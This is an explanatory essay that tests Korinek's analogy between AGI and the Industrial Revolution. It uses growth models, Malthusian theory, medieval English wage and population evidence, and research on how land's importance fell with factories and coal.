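# Would AGI End the Industrial Age as the Industrial Revolution Ended the Malthusian Regime? Factors of Production and Growth

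## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end the Industrial Age just as industrialisation ended the Malthusian era. AGI means AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The Malthusian era is named after Thomas Malthus, who around 1800 described an economy in which every gain in production leads to more people and leaves the average person about as poor as before. In the Industrial Age, which followed and continues today, machines and factories accumulate, workers are scarce, and income per person in the richest countries grows by about 2 per cent a year.

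An economy makes output from factors of production, namely land, labour, and capital such as machines and buildings. Korinek argues that in each age one factor was the bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limited output however much people added of the others. Land was the bottleneck before industrialisation, and labour has been since. Labour would no longer be the bottleneck with AI systems and capable robots, because they would do human work and people could build them in any number. A few months later, Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) attributed the change to AI "making labor reproducible". He still held this view in April 2026, when he discussed it in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026) and said that AI would in some ways be an even bigger change than the Industrial Revolution.

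### Three ages, three production functions

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Korinek sums up each age in one such formula. For the Malthusian age it is

Y = A F(Z, L)

where Y is output, L is labour and Z is land (Korinek writes T for land; Z is the symbol from here on). A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, and it rises with better technology and organisation. F is the rule by which land and labour combine. Growth models usually give it constant returns to scale, which means that doubling everything inside the brackets doubles output.

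In Korinek's account of the Malthusian age, A barely changed and Z did not change, but population grew until one more person added only as much output as that person needed to survive. At that point, in Korinek's words, "the marginal human was dispensable". Land was the most valuable factor. Whether this account fits the historical evidence on land, wages and population is a separate question from whether its logic holds.

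For the Industrial Age the formula is

Y = A F(K, L)

Here K is capital, and the equation no longer includes land. A now grows steadily, and K grows with it because people invest part of what they produce. L grows slowly and does not respond much to income, so economists usually take it as given. Workers became scarce relative to everything else, and wages rose. Korinek writes that output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. In the later summary he applies the same figure to living standards. That is the better reading, because population also grew and total output must have risen by more. The figure also fits the usual growth rate, since 2 per cent a year for 150 years multiplies income by about 19.5.

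For the age of AGI Korinek writes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines that do human work, meaning AI computing power and robots. The plus sign carries most of the argument. It makes a unit of M a perfect substitute for a unit of L, so that ten workers and ninety machines produce exactly what a hundred workers would. Korinek draws two conclusions. Output grows faster, because people can now build every input in the formula, and because machines that do research also speed up the growth of A. And human labour becomes no scarcer than the machines that replace it, so wages fall as the machines multiply.

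The formulas show that the two transitions work differently. Industrialisation moved production towards things that needed less land, and Z disappeared from the formula. AGI would leave the need for labour unchanged but supply a manufactured equivalent. The outcomes may still be similar, but what happened to land is not necessarily a guide to what will happen to labour.

The third formula describes full automation, in which machines can do every task in production, including physical ones, so AGI alone would not be enough. Korinek takes the arrival of AGI as given, for the sake of clarity, and assumes that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after. He adds in a footnote that such robots will probably take longer than five years, and that AGI would probably design them if humans had not done so first. The assumption about robots matters a great deal, because Korinek estimated on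 the podcast that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy. In an interview with Tim Sablik (2025), *Anton Korinek*, he said that people were perhaps underestimating robotics and that he expected it to advance very quickly within a few years. Yet *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and gives that as the main reason its modelling stops at 2030.

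Land is also missing from the third formula. Korinek concludes that no fixed factor holds growth back any longer, but he gets this result because his simple model leaves such factors out. Later in the same paper, he says that land, energy and raw materials are inputs in limited supply and that their relative prices may rise.

### The concepts, starting with a village of farmers

An example from *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* in CORE Econ's online economics textbook can explain several of the terms these models use. On the same land, 800 farmers produce 504,000 kilograms of grain and 1,600 farmers produce 778,000. Doubling the number of farmers raises output by only 54 per cent, so grain per farmer falls from 630 kilograms to 486.

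The marginal product of a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it. The 800 additional farmers together add 274,000 kilograms, or about 343 each, far less than the 630 the average farmer produced before they came. In a competitive market, the marginal product sets a factor's pay, since no landowner will give a farmer more grain than the farmer adds.

The output elasticity of a factor is the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in that factor. If it stays constant between the two points in the example, it is about 0.63 for labour, so 1 per cent more farmers would grow about 0.63 per cent more grain. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities of all the factors add up to one, which leaves about 0.37 for land. The symbol τ stands for land's output elasticity and α for capital's.

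A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to a factor. When every factor earns its marginal product, its share equals its output elasticity, so the farmers receive 63 per cent of the grain and the landowners 37 per cent. With 800 farmers, each farmer gets about 395 kilograms and the landowners get 188,000 in total. With 1,600 farmers, each gets about 305 kilograms and the landowners get 291,000. The shares are unchanged, but each farmer is poorer and the landowners are richer because more farmers are working the same land. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors use a figure of 60 per cent for labour's share in the United States today. In interviews, Korinek rounds it to two-thirds.

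A scarce factor limits output less when other factors can easily replace it. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two factors divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their marginal products. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. If firms respond by using 0.3 per cent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.3. If they use 2 per cent more, it is 2. Two factors are gross complements if their elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

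The difference matters a lot once capital accumulates. The table shows an economy with one unit of labour, in which one unit of capital yields one unit of output and the two factors start with equal shares. Capital then grows while labour and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 units of capital | Output with 100 units of capital | Labour share with 100 units of capital |
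|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 9% |

At 0.5, output can never pass 2, whatever the stock of capital. Labour is then a bottleneck in the strict sense, and nearly all income goes to workers. At 2 there is no ceiling, and labour's share dwindles. (Actual labour shares have not climbed towards 99 per cent, because technology has kept raising what each worker can do, so that labour in effect has grown along with capital.)

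Gechert and his co-authors collected 3,186 published estimates of this elasticity for capital and labour from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They found that much of this came from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour statistically significant results. Correcting for it lowered the mean to 0.5, and giving more weight to the methods they considered best lowered it to 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval extending up to 0.6. On this evidence, capital and labour are still firmly complements, which supports Korinek's description of the present age. In the third formula, the elasticity between human workers and machines is infinite.

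Whether a bottleneck lasts depends on whether people can make more of the scarce factor. A factor is reproducible if people can increase its quantity by devoting output to it. Suppose each of 100 machines produces enough in a year to pay for 0.3 of a new machine. If the owners reinvest a third of that output and nothing wears out, they will have 110 machines after one year, 121 after two and 200 after a little more than seven. Land is a fixed factor, which means its quantity does not rise when output rises. Spending the same output on 100 hectares of land would raise the price of the land but would not add any hectares.

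A reproducible factor can be expensive for a while. Korinek's example in 2024 was an Nvidia chip that cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it. He was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. A factor can also change category. Labour was reproducible in the Malthusian age, when more food meant more people. In the Industrial Age it behaves much more like a fixed factor, since higher output no longer leads to more workers.

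### What would count as the end of the Industrial Age

Korinek's comparison contains three claims: the limiting factor changes, the growth rate rises lastingly and by a large multiple, and the division of income changes. All three hold in his simple model, but *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a review of growth models, describes cases in which only some do. Machines might reproduce themselves without human help but replace people less well in making consumer goods. In one special case of this kind, growth soars while the labour share stays the same. Output might instead require a natural resource in fixed supply. Labour would then no longer be the limiting factor and would lose its share of income, but the resource would eventually hold back growth, and its owners would collect almost all income.

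One way to test whether a factor limits output is to ask how much output would rise in the long run if that factor grew by 10 per cent and the reproducible factors adjusted. In the Malthusian formula, 10 per cent more land eventually feeds 10 per cent more people, and output rises by 10 per cent. In the industrial formula, 10 per cent more workers attract 10 per cent more capital, and output also rises by 10 per cent. The Industrial Age is over in this sense when 10 per cent more or fewer workers would make little difference to long-run output, because machines do the work anyway. Since nobody can run this experiment, the practical sign would be an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that rises from well below one to above one across the whole economy, not just in a few occupations.

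The test allows some bottlenecks to remain. Korinek agreed when the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that capital would become the limiting factor once AI did the work. This is compatible with the 2024 paper because the economy can relieve a shortage of capital by producing more of it.

To judge the growth claim, we need a figure for how much growth would speed up. Trammell and Korinek treat steady growth of output per person and a steady labour share as the two regularities that mark industrial economies. Economists call both "Kaldor facts", after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. Neither a modest acceleration nor a single large jump in output followed by a return to 2 per cent growth would end the Industrial Age. For example, in 2023 Korinek predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. GDP would then be about 16 per cent higher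 at the end than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but still fits the industrial pattern.

Industrialisation raised growth in income per person from almost nothing to about 2 per cent a year and held it there for generations, so a comparable break has to be large and lasting. Any exact threshold is a convention, but a reasonable one is growth of 10 per cent a year in output per person, in the richest countries, for at least two decades. That is five times the industrial rate, and long enough to rule out an investment boom. Income would double about every seven years instead of every 35. The threshold applies to the richest countries because poorer ones have grown that fast while catching up. Much of the literature sets a higher threshold, using "explosive growth" to mean that world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year and so doubles in under three years. Some models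 also predict superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, but the analogy could hold without explosive or superexponential growth.

The test for income is the labour share, which has slipped in many countries in recent decades. A lasting fall to below 30 per cent, half the present American figure, would mark a new age, provided the income had moved to the owners of machines or of fixed factors such as land. A fall of a few more points would not. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and their co-authors model, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. That growth is fast enough to meet the growth test, though nothing in the scenario shows that it would last, and the labour share is halfway to the 30 per cent threshold. Physical work still needs people, and wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34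 per cent higher than they would have been without AI.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls because total output is growing too. If workers went from earning 60 per cent of an output of 100 to earning 20 per cent of an output of 400, their total pay would rise from 60 to 80. Korinek's 2024 paper makes the stronger prediction that wages themselves will fall. In his review with Trammell, whether wages rise or fall depends on returns to scale, how much natural resources matter, and which inputs new technology improves.

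## How the Malthusian economy held incomes down

Korinek's formula for the Malthusian age does not specify how land and labour combine. Models of the period usually assume that each has a constant output elasticity, which gives

Y = A Z^τ L^(1−τ)

where τ is land's output elasticity and 1 − τ is labour's. Dividing output by the number of people gives income per person:

Y/L = A (Z/L)^τ

Income per person therefore depends on productivity and land per person. The wage is a constant fraction of that income, 1 − τ, and landowners receive the rest as rent.

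Malthus also assumed that when incomes rise, couples marry earlier and fewer people die of want or disease, so the population grows faster. When incomes fall, the population grows more slowly or shrinks.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and better farming methods double productivity. Wages double at once, because the same people produce twice as much on the same land. Then the population starts to grow, each worker has less land, and wages fall. They return to their old level when the population has quadrupled. Each person then has a quarter as much land as before, which halves income per person (the square root of a quarter is a half) and cancels the gain from higher productivity.

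| Stage | Productivity | Population | Wage | Total output and rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Population has quadrupled | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Landowners keep their gain because four times as many people now compete for the same land. Workers gain only until the population catches up.

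The same reasoning works for steady progress. If productivity grows at a rate g_A and population at a rate n, income per person grows at g_A − τn. While that is positive, incomes rise and population growth speeds up. While it is negative, incomes fall and population growth slows. The economy settles where the two terms cancel:

n = g_A/τ

With τ at 0.5, productivity growth of 0.1 per cent a year supports population growth of 0.2 per cent a year, and income per person does not grow. With a smaller τ, the same productivity growth supports faster population growth, because crowding reduces income per person less when land matters less to production.

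*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) sets out a version of the model in which parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and each child costs a fixed amount to raise. That share and that cost determine the level at which income settles. If a child costs ten sacks of grain and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, the population is stable when income is 50 sacks, which pays for exactly one surviving child per parent. Above 50 sacks the population grows, and below 50 it shrinks. Technology does not enter this calculation, so a one-off invention leaves long-run income at 50 sacks, whereas a higher cost of children would raise it.

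### Technology, population and income across countries

If the model is right, places with better technology should have had more people before industrialisation, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Large populations may also produce more inventions, so a link between technology and population could run in either direction. They therefore used the number of years since people in each country took up farming as a stand-in for technology. Early farming societies had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport, and Ashraf and Galor confirmed that these societies still had more advanced technology in the years 1 and 1000.

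Something else might have caused both early farming and dense settlement. A further test therefore used only the differences in when farming began that could be traced to the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication. Those species influenced when farming began, but there is little reason to think they affected population thousands of years later in any other way.

The income data for 1500 cover 31 countries. Among these, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per person. Land that was 1 per cent more productive went with 0.58 per cent more people and 0.04 per cent more income. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the test with wild species, which covered 96 countries, the effect of a 1 per cent longer history of farming on population density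 was even larger, at about 2.1 per cent.

The model predicts this pattern, but 31 countries are too few to estimate the effect on income precisely. Given the standard error of 0.14, the true figure could be as high as 0.4, and the sample was too small to repeat the wild-species test for income. The evidence is as consistent with a small effect on income as with no effect. *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development* (Galor, 2010) makes the weaker claim that progress went mainly into population and made a "glacial contribution" to income per person.

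The data are a bigger problem. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2023) argued that most of the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. For example, the atlas gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. McEvedy and Jones also tended to infer a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. To the extent they did, density follows technology in the data because they assumed it would.

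Where the atlas gives only a regional total, Ashraf and Galor also assumed that every modern country in the region had the same population density. When Guinnane dropped these countries, the estimated effect of early farming on density stayed statistically significant, but its size changed dramatically.

The economist Angus Maddison's income figures may have a similar problem. If Maddison filled gaps by assuming that all poor farming societies were equally poor, the test would again be circular. To address this, Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries that share the same income figure. The income effects stayed small, although some for the year 1000 became statistically significant. But the reweighted test still relies on guesses about income. The cross-country results are compatible with the Malthusian model, but a country with good records offers a better test.

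### What the Black Death reveals about English wages

England has wage records from the thirteenth century onwards, and its population history is unusually well researched. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 by comparing the wages of unskilled building workers with the size of the population, decade by decade.

In England, repeated plagues cut the population by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly what they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had grown little, if at all, since otherwise the same number of people on the same land would have earned more.

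To turn this into an estimate, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how much wages fall when the population rises. Fitting a line through all the data could give a misleading answer, because wages also affect population. They therefore used the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, because it killed people for reasons unrelated to changes in wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. They found that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in population. The plague shrank the population by an estimated 32 per cent, which, compounded at that rate, would raise wages by roughly 31 per cent.

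The figure of 0.7 differs slightly from τ. When more people crowd onto the land, output per person falls, and so does capital per person, which lowers wages further. Allowing for capital gives an estimate of 0.54 for τ before the Industrial Revolution, close to the 0.5 in the example above. The formula n = g_A/τ still holds with capital in the model, provided the return on capital does not change.

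With this slope, they could attribute to productivity any change in wages that population and capital did not explain. On average, productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600 (95 per cent interval −1 to 1 per cent per decade). It then grew by about 2 per cent per decade until 1800. The large changes in England's wages before 1600 therefore happened because people died and the population later recovered.

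The formula also allows a cross-check using world population, which grew by an estimated 0.6 per cent per decade between 1200 and 1500. Multiplying by 0.7, their simpler estimate of τ without capital, gives productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent per decade, within the range for England. At that pace, productivity would take more than 1,700 years to double.

All of this assumes that employers paid workers their marginal product. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, called this a very strong assumption for medieval England. Many peasants were copyholders, who held land under the customs of a manor, and villages farmed open fields and shared commons. Robinson also pointed to women's wages after the Black Death as evidence that the labour market was not very competitive.

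Bouscasse and colleagues partly addressed the possibility that employers paid workers less than their marginal product. If employers always paid, say, 20 per cent less, wages would still move in proportion to marginal product and the estimates would not change. If the gap shrank slowly over the centuries, the estimates would include the change as productivity growth, but the error would be small. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because they were freer than peasants who owed labour to a lord.

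That answer works less well for the Black Death itself. If the plague suddenly weakened the lords' hold over workers, wages rose between the 1340s and the 1360s partly for that reason. The method attributes the whole rise to scarcer labour, so its estimate of the slope would be too steep. The authors also estimated the slope from the whole period instead of from the plague alone and got a very similar history of productivity. This makes a large error less likely, although the second method also assumes a competitive labour market.

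### How long wages could stay high

In England, population responded only weakly to income. Real daily wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, yet in the main version of the model by Bouscasse and colleagues this added only about 3 per cent per decade to population growth. That is too weak a response to support the strict Malthusian view, often called the iron law of wages, that population growth soon returns wages to subsistence, the least that people need to survive and replace themselves.

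They measure the speed of adjustment by its half-life, the time the population needs to recover half its losses from a plague. In the main version this is 354 years. In a second version, which lets the number of days worked each year vary, it is 116 years. Two earlier studies of England found 107 and 431 years. The third row of the table in the worked example shows the position after one half-life. By their estimates, 116 to 354 years after an invention that doubled wages, workers would still earn 41 per cent more than before it.

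Annual income depends on the number of days worked as well as the daily wage. The historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death, when daily wages were higher. On their figures, annual income rose by 70 per cent between 1270 and 1440, not by 161 per cent. This smaller rise in income implies a stronger population response, with a doubling of income adding about 6 percentage points to population growth per decade.

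The assumption about working days also affects whether there is good evidence for the Malthusian mechanism. The 95 per cent interval for the response of population to income excludes zero when working days vary, but includes zero when they are held constant. Without that response, nothing would pull wages back. The case for the population half of the model therefore depends partly on how much working time changed, which historians still dispute. The land half, in which more people meant lower wages, has firmer support.

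Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* argued that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. One of the main objections in *The Malthus delusion*, by the economic historian Persson (2008), was that births in Clark's own English data showed no significant response to income, and deaths, if anything, moved opposite to the Malthusian prediction. Persson also argued that shocks to population and wages lasted so long that no Malthusian equilibrium existed. The later English estimates support him on how weak the response was, but they are still consistent with a very slow return to equilibrium.

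Persson also argued that incomes were too high to fit the theory. He put subsistence at about $400 a year in 1990 prices. Even cautious estimates for the Roman Empire are more than twice that, and England in 1688 reached about 3.5 times as much. These averages include landowners' incomes, however. If workers received half of all output, they could still be living at subsistence when the average income was twice that level, but they would be well above it when the average was 3.5 times as high.

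Clark may not have meant bare survival by "subsistence". *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* describes the book as arguing that living standards were above subsistence but unchanging. Persson and others disputed that too. *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history* (Clark, 2008) answers four reviews of the book, two of which argued that world incomes had risen between the Stone Age and 1800.

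Persson based part of his case for rising incomes on the growth of towns, since farmers must feed the people who live in them. He calculated that if the urban share of a population rose from 5 to 20 per cent, with plausible assumptions about diet and inequality, output per farm worker must have more than tripled, or slightly more than doubled if the region imported a tenth of its food. Ashraf and Galor, by contrast, regard towns as a sign of advanced technology that has little bearing on living standards in the long run. Their view may explain why townspeople and landlords could multiply while farmers stayed poor. It does not fully answer Persson, because his calculation concerns average income and already allows for growing inequality.

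Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, objected that Clark's estimates of English incomes start from men's daily wages and assume a constant number of working days. They prefer estimates built up from output, and the series Broadberry and co-authors published in 2015 shows slow but steady growth in income per person from 1270. Changes in working time could explain some of the difference from Clark's estimates, because people who work more days can earn more in a year without becoming more productive. When Bouscasse and colleagues let working days vary, they still found that sustained productivity growth began around 1600. Their results also barely changed when they used Broadberry and co-authors' population figures for the years before 1540.

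### Permanent progress, permanently higher wages

Persson's most important point was theoretical. He and the economist Peter Skott had shown in the 1980s that, in a Malthusian economy with steady technical progress, income settles permanently above subsistence. It settles at subsistence only if progress stops.

This follows from the formula for population growth. To keep income per person constant, the population has to grow at g_A/τ. But people have larger families, or bury fewer children, only if they are better off. Faster progress therefore requires a higher income to keep the population growing at the necessary rate. If γ stands for the strength of the population's response to income, the long-run wage is

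log wage = g_A/(τγ) + a constant

The constant reflects conditions such as hygiene, marriage customs and violence. Income per person is still flat in the long run, but at a higher level when progress is faster.

The effect is large when γ is as low as it was in England. In the version with varying working days, Bouscasse and colleagues put τ at 0.49 and γ at 0.09. At those values, productivity growth of only 3 per cent per decade doubles the long-run wage, and 6 per cent quadruples it. They use this result to answer critics who cite ancient Rome, Song China or the Dutch golden age against Malthus. They argue that modest progress could keep incomes high for several hundred years, and that when it faltered, wages would take centuries to fall back.

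Korinek's statement that "the marginal human was dispensable" is therefore too strong for the whole age. An English labourer in 1440 produced far more than one in 1300, and wages stayed high for generations. The English evidence gives the most support to his claim that land was the bottleneck. When the population recovered, workers lost most of what they had gained, because there was no more land than before.

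The productivity growth that began around 1600 would not have ended the Malthusian regime by itself. Allowing for changes in the number of days worked, productivity grew by about 3 per cent per decade between 1600 and 1800. If land had remained as important in production as before, English wages would have risen slowly towards twice their old long-run level and then levelled off, with all further productivity growth going into a larger population. But land's share in production began to fall after 1760.

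## How production came to depend less on land

In the Malthusian model, better farming leads to more people on the same land, and land matters as much as before. Its importance falls only if people find ways of producing that need less of it. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, built one of the most prominent models of how this could happen. (Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1950s, has capital and labour but no land.)

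### Farms and factories

The economy in the model can make a single good in two ways. Farms use land, capital and labour, while factories use only capital and labour. With the values that Hansen and Prescott chose, the production functions are

Farms: Y = A_farm Z^0.3 K^0.1 L^0.6

Factories: Y = A_factory K^0.4 L^0.6

People know both methods from the start, but factories are at first too unproductive to pay. A firm builds one only if

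A_factory > (r/0.4)^0.4 (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of using one unit of capital. The right-hand side is what the labour and capital for one unit of output would cost if A_factory were 1. The condition therefore means that a factory must be able to make the good for less than it sells for.

Suppose a farm worker produces 100 sacks of grain. The worker gets 60, the owner of the tools and animals gets 10, and the landowner gets 30. At these prices, the cheapest way to run a factory is with four times as much capital per worker as on a farm. For each worker, the factory pays 60 sacks in wages, 40 for capital and nothing for land, so it breaks even if the worker makes goods worth 100 sacks. If the worker makes only 90, nobody builds the factory, even though everybody knows how to build it.

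In the Malthusian regime, population growth holds wages and the return on capital roughly constant in the long run, so the target stays at 100 sacks. A_factory keeps rising, however slowly, so a factory worker can eventually beat the target. Hansen and Prescott prove that this must happen in their model, without any change in preferences, policy or the pace of invention. They left out institutions that can stop firms from adopting new methods, which they suggest may explain why England industrialised before China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

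Once factories are profitable, workers and capital leave the farms until wages and returns are the same in both. Some farming always continues, because land has no other use in the model and its owners accept whatever rent they can get. Land's share of total income is 30 per cent of the farms' share of output, so landowners receive 15 per cent of income when farms produce half of all output and 3 per cent when farms produce a tenth. Population growth also puts less and less pressure on wages, since people can build more capital for additional workers but cannot make more land. In the long run the economy behaves as in Korinek's industrial formula, Y = A F(K, L).

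In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the share of labour and capital used on farms falls from 100 per cent to less than 1 per cent over three 35-year generations. The value of land also falls relative to output. Hansen and Prescott point to a similar decline in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870, 37 per cent in 1929 and 9 per cent in 1990.

The model explains how incomes could keep rising once production no longer depended on land, but it does not explain why they rose by 2 per cent a year. That rate follows from the productivity growth that Hansen and Prescott assumed. They chose about 0.09 per cent a year for farms, to match population growth before 1800, and about 1.2 per cent for factories, to match income growth after the Second World War. When production does not use land, capital grows along with output, and income per person grows at the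 rate of productivity growth divided by labour's elasticity, which is 1.2/0.6, or 2 per cent. If factory productivity had grown as slowly as farm productivity, income per person would have grown by only 0.15 per cent a year.

The escape is less certain if the new methods do not improve on their own. *The Global Industrial Revolution* (Lucas and Sáenz, 2025) builds on the two-technology model but assumes that the modern sector depends on skills, which grow only if parents invest in their children's education. Parents can afford this once farm productivity has outpaced population for long enough. If population catches up first, income settles a little above its old level.

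### Why not earlier or later?

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the farm-and-factory model to English data from 1245 to 1845. They set factory productivity so that factories would first become profitable in 1745, so they did not predict when industrialisation would begin. But they could test whether that date depended on how well farming had done in earlier centuries.

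In their data, which came from Clark, the productivity of land-based production peaked around 1445 and then fell. While it was high, a farm worker produced more, so factories had to be more productive to compete. In their simulation without the later fall, industrialisation still begins in 1745, because population growth brings income per person back down, and with it the productivity factories need to compete.

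Clark's productivity estimates are disputed. A later version of the series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. They also point out that Hansen and colleagues used the 2010 series, in which an error creates a false drop of about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550. The error probably makes little difference to the timing, since the starting date did not change when Hansen and colleagues removed the whole decline after 1445. Their experiment does not explain why factory methods became good enough in the eighteenth century, because they chose that part of the data themselves.

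Industrialisation takes longer in this version. Factories employ 12 per cent of labour and 31 per cent of capital in the first 25-year period. Their share passes 95 per cent for capital in 1870 and for labour in 1895, a century and a half after the start. One reason is that Hansen and colleagues let factory productivity grow by only 10 per cent every 25 years until 1870.

### Measuring the fall from rents

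Real economies do not divide neatly into farms that need land and factories that need none. Bouscasse and colleagues instead estimated a single production function for England and let its output elasticities change from decade to decade after 1760.

In a competitive market, total rent divided by total wages equals land's elasticity divided by labour's. If those elasticities had stayed the same, total rent would have grown as fast as total wages. England's population and capital stock grew rapidly after 1760, which would have driven land rents much higher if production had still needed land as much as before, but rents rose only modestly.

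| Output elasticity | 1760 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Land (τ) | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Capital (α) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Labour | 0.23 | 0.36 |

On these estimates, the ratio of rents to wages fell from about 2.3 to 0.8 because the wage bill grew much faster than rents.

Allowing for the fall in land's elasticity also lowers the estimate of productivity growth. If productivity and capital per person stay the same, a doubling of the population cuts income per person by 31 per cent with an elasticity of 0.54, but by 18 per cent with an elasticity of 0.29. Real wages rose over the period despite rapid population growth, so something must have offset the crowding. Bouscasse and colleagues needed productivity growth of 16 per cent per decade between 1800 and 1870 to fit the data when they held land's elasticity constant, but only 5 per cent when they let it fall.

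The second figure required a different measure of productivity. When elasticities change, the growth of A depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to count labour in days or years. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore compared the production functions of neighbouring decades. They calculated the ratio of the later function's output to the earlier one's, first using the earlier decade's inputs and then the later decade's, and took the geometric average of the two ratios.

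Invention may still have contributed as much as people had thought, despite the lower figure. The steam engine, for example, reduced the need for land. That effect counts as productivity growth if a model holds elasticities constant, but much of it counts as a change in the structure of production if the model lets them vary. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions depends on how detailed a model one wants.

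### Why the figures for land disagree

An elasticity of 0.54 is about twice the land share of 0.25 that Hansen and colleagues used for farming. Their share is close to the 0.3 in the original model, a value Hansen and Prescott chose without good data on factor shares before 1800.

Tepper and Borowiecki (2013), in *Accounting for Breakout in Britain*, used historical records to calculate landowners' share of national income, multiplying agriculture's share by the fraction of farm income that went to rent. By their preferred estimates, landowners received 23 per cent of national income in 1700, 22 per cent in 1760, 17 per cent in 1800 and 11 per cent in 1841. With a lower estimate of how many people worked in farming, the share was 14 per cent in 1700 and 1760, and 9 per cent in 1841.

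Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how steeply wages fell when population grew. That slope equals land's share only if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is one. If the elasticity is lower, extra workers are less useful without extra land, so wages fall more steeply and the slope exceeds land's share. In the simplest version of their model, without capital, land's share equals the slope multiplied by the elasticity. With their slope of 0.70 and an elasticity of 0.66, taken from another study, the share is 46 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 0.3 for the share to match the measured 22 per cent.

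The estimate for labour is another reason not to read these elasticities as shares of income, since it would mean that English workers received only 23 per cent of national income before 1760. The 0.54 is better understood as a measure of how much crowding reduced wages than of how much landowners earned.

The methods give more similar estimates of how much land's importance declined. The elasticity fell by 46 per cent between 1760 and 1860, and the rent share in Tepper and Borowiecki's preferred series halved between 1760 and 1841.

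### How much land did coal replace?

Before people burned coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from land, which supplied fodder for draught animals, food for workers, and firewood. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated how much energy England and Wales used from each source. The table groups his figures, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

| Energy used (petajoules a year) | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
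|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, people and firewood | 58 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 120 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Between 1700 and 1850, energy from coal increased twentyfold, while energy from everything else rose by about 70 per cent.

Land may have begun to lose importance well before 1760. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute its decline mainly to the steam engine, but coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, when steam engines were barely in use. Even in 1800, steam engines burned only about a tenth of England's coal, according to an estimate quoted in Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Most of the rest provided heat, which people would otherwise have had to get from wood. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates cannot show an earlier decline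 because they hold the elasticities constant until 1760, partly for lack of earlier data on capital.

It is surprisingly hard to say how much land coal saved. Britain produced roughly 13 million tons in 1800, judging by the value and price that Tepper and Borowiecki report. They consider several ways of converting coal into land:

- An acre of woodland yields as much energy in a year as 0.38 tons of coal. By this measure, Britain's coal replaced about 35 million acres, more than the whole area of England.
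- An acre's yield of firewood cost as much as 7.6 tons of coal, which makes 1.7 million acres.
- An acre of farmland earned as much rent as a coal site producing 50 tons, which makes about 260,000 acres.

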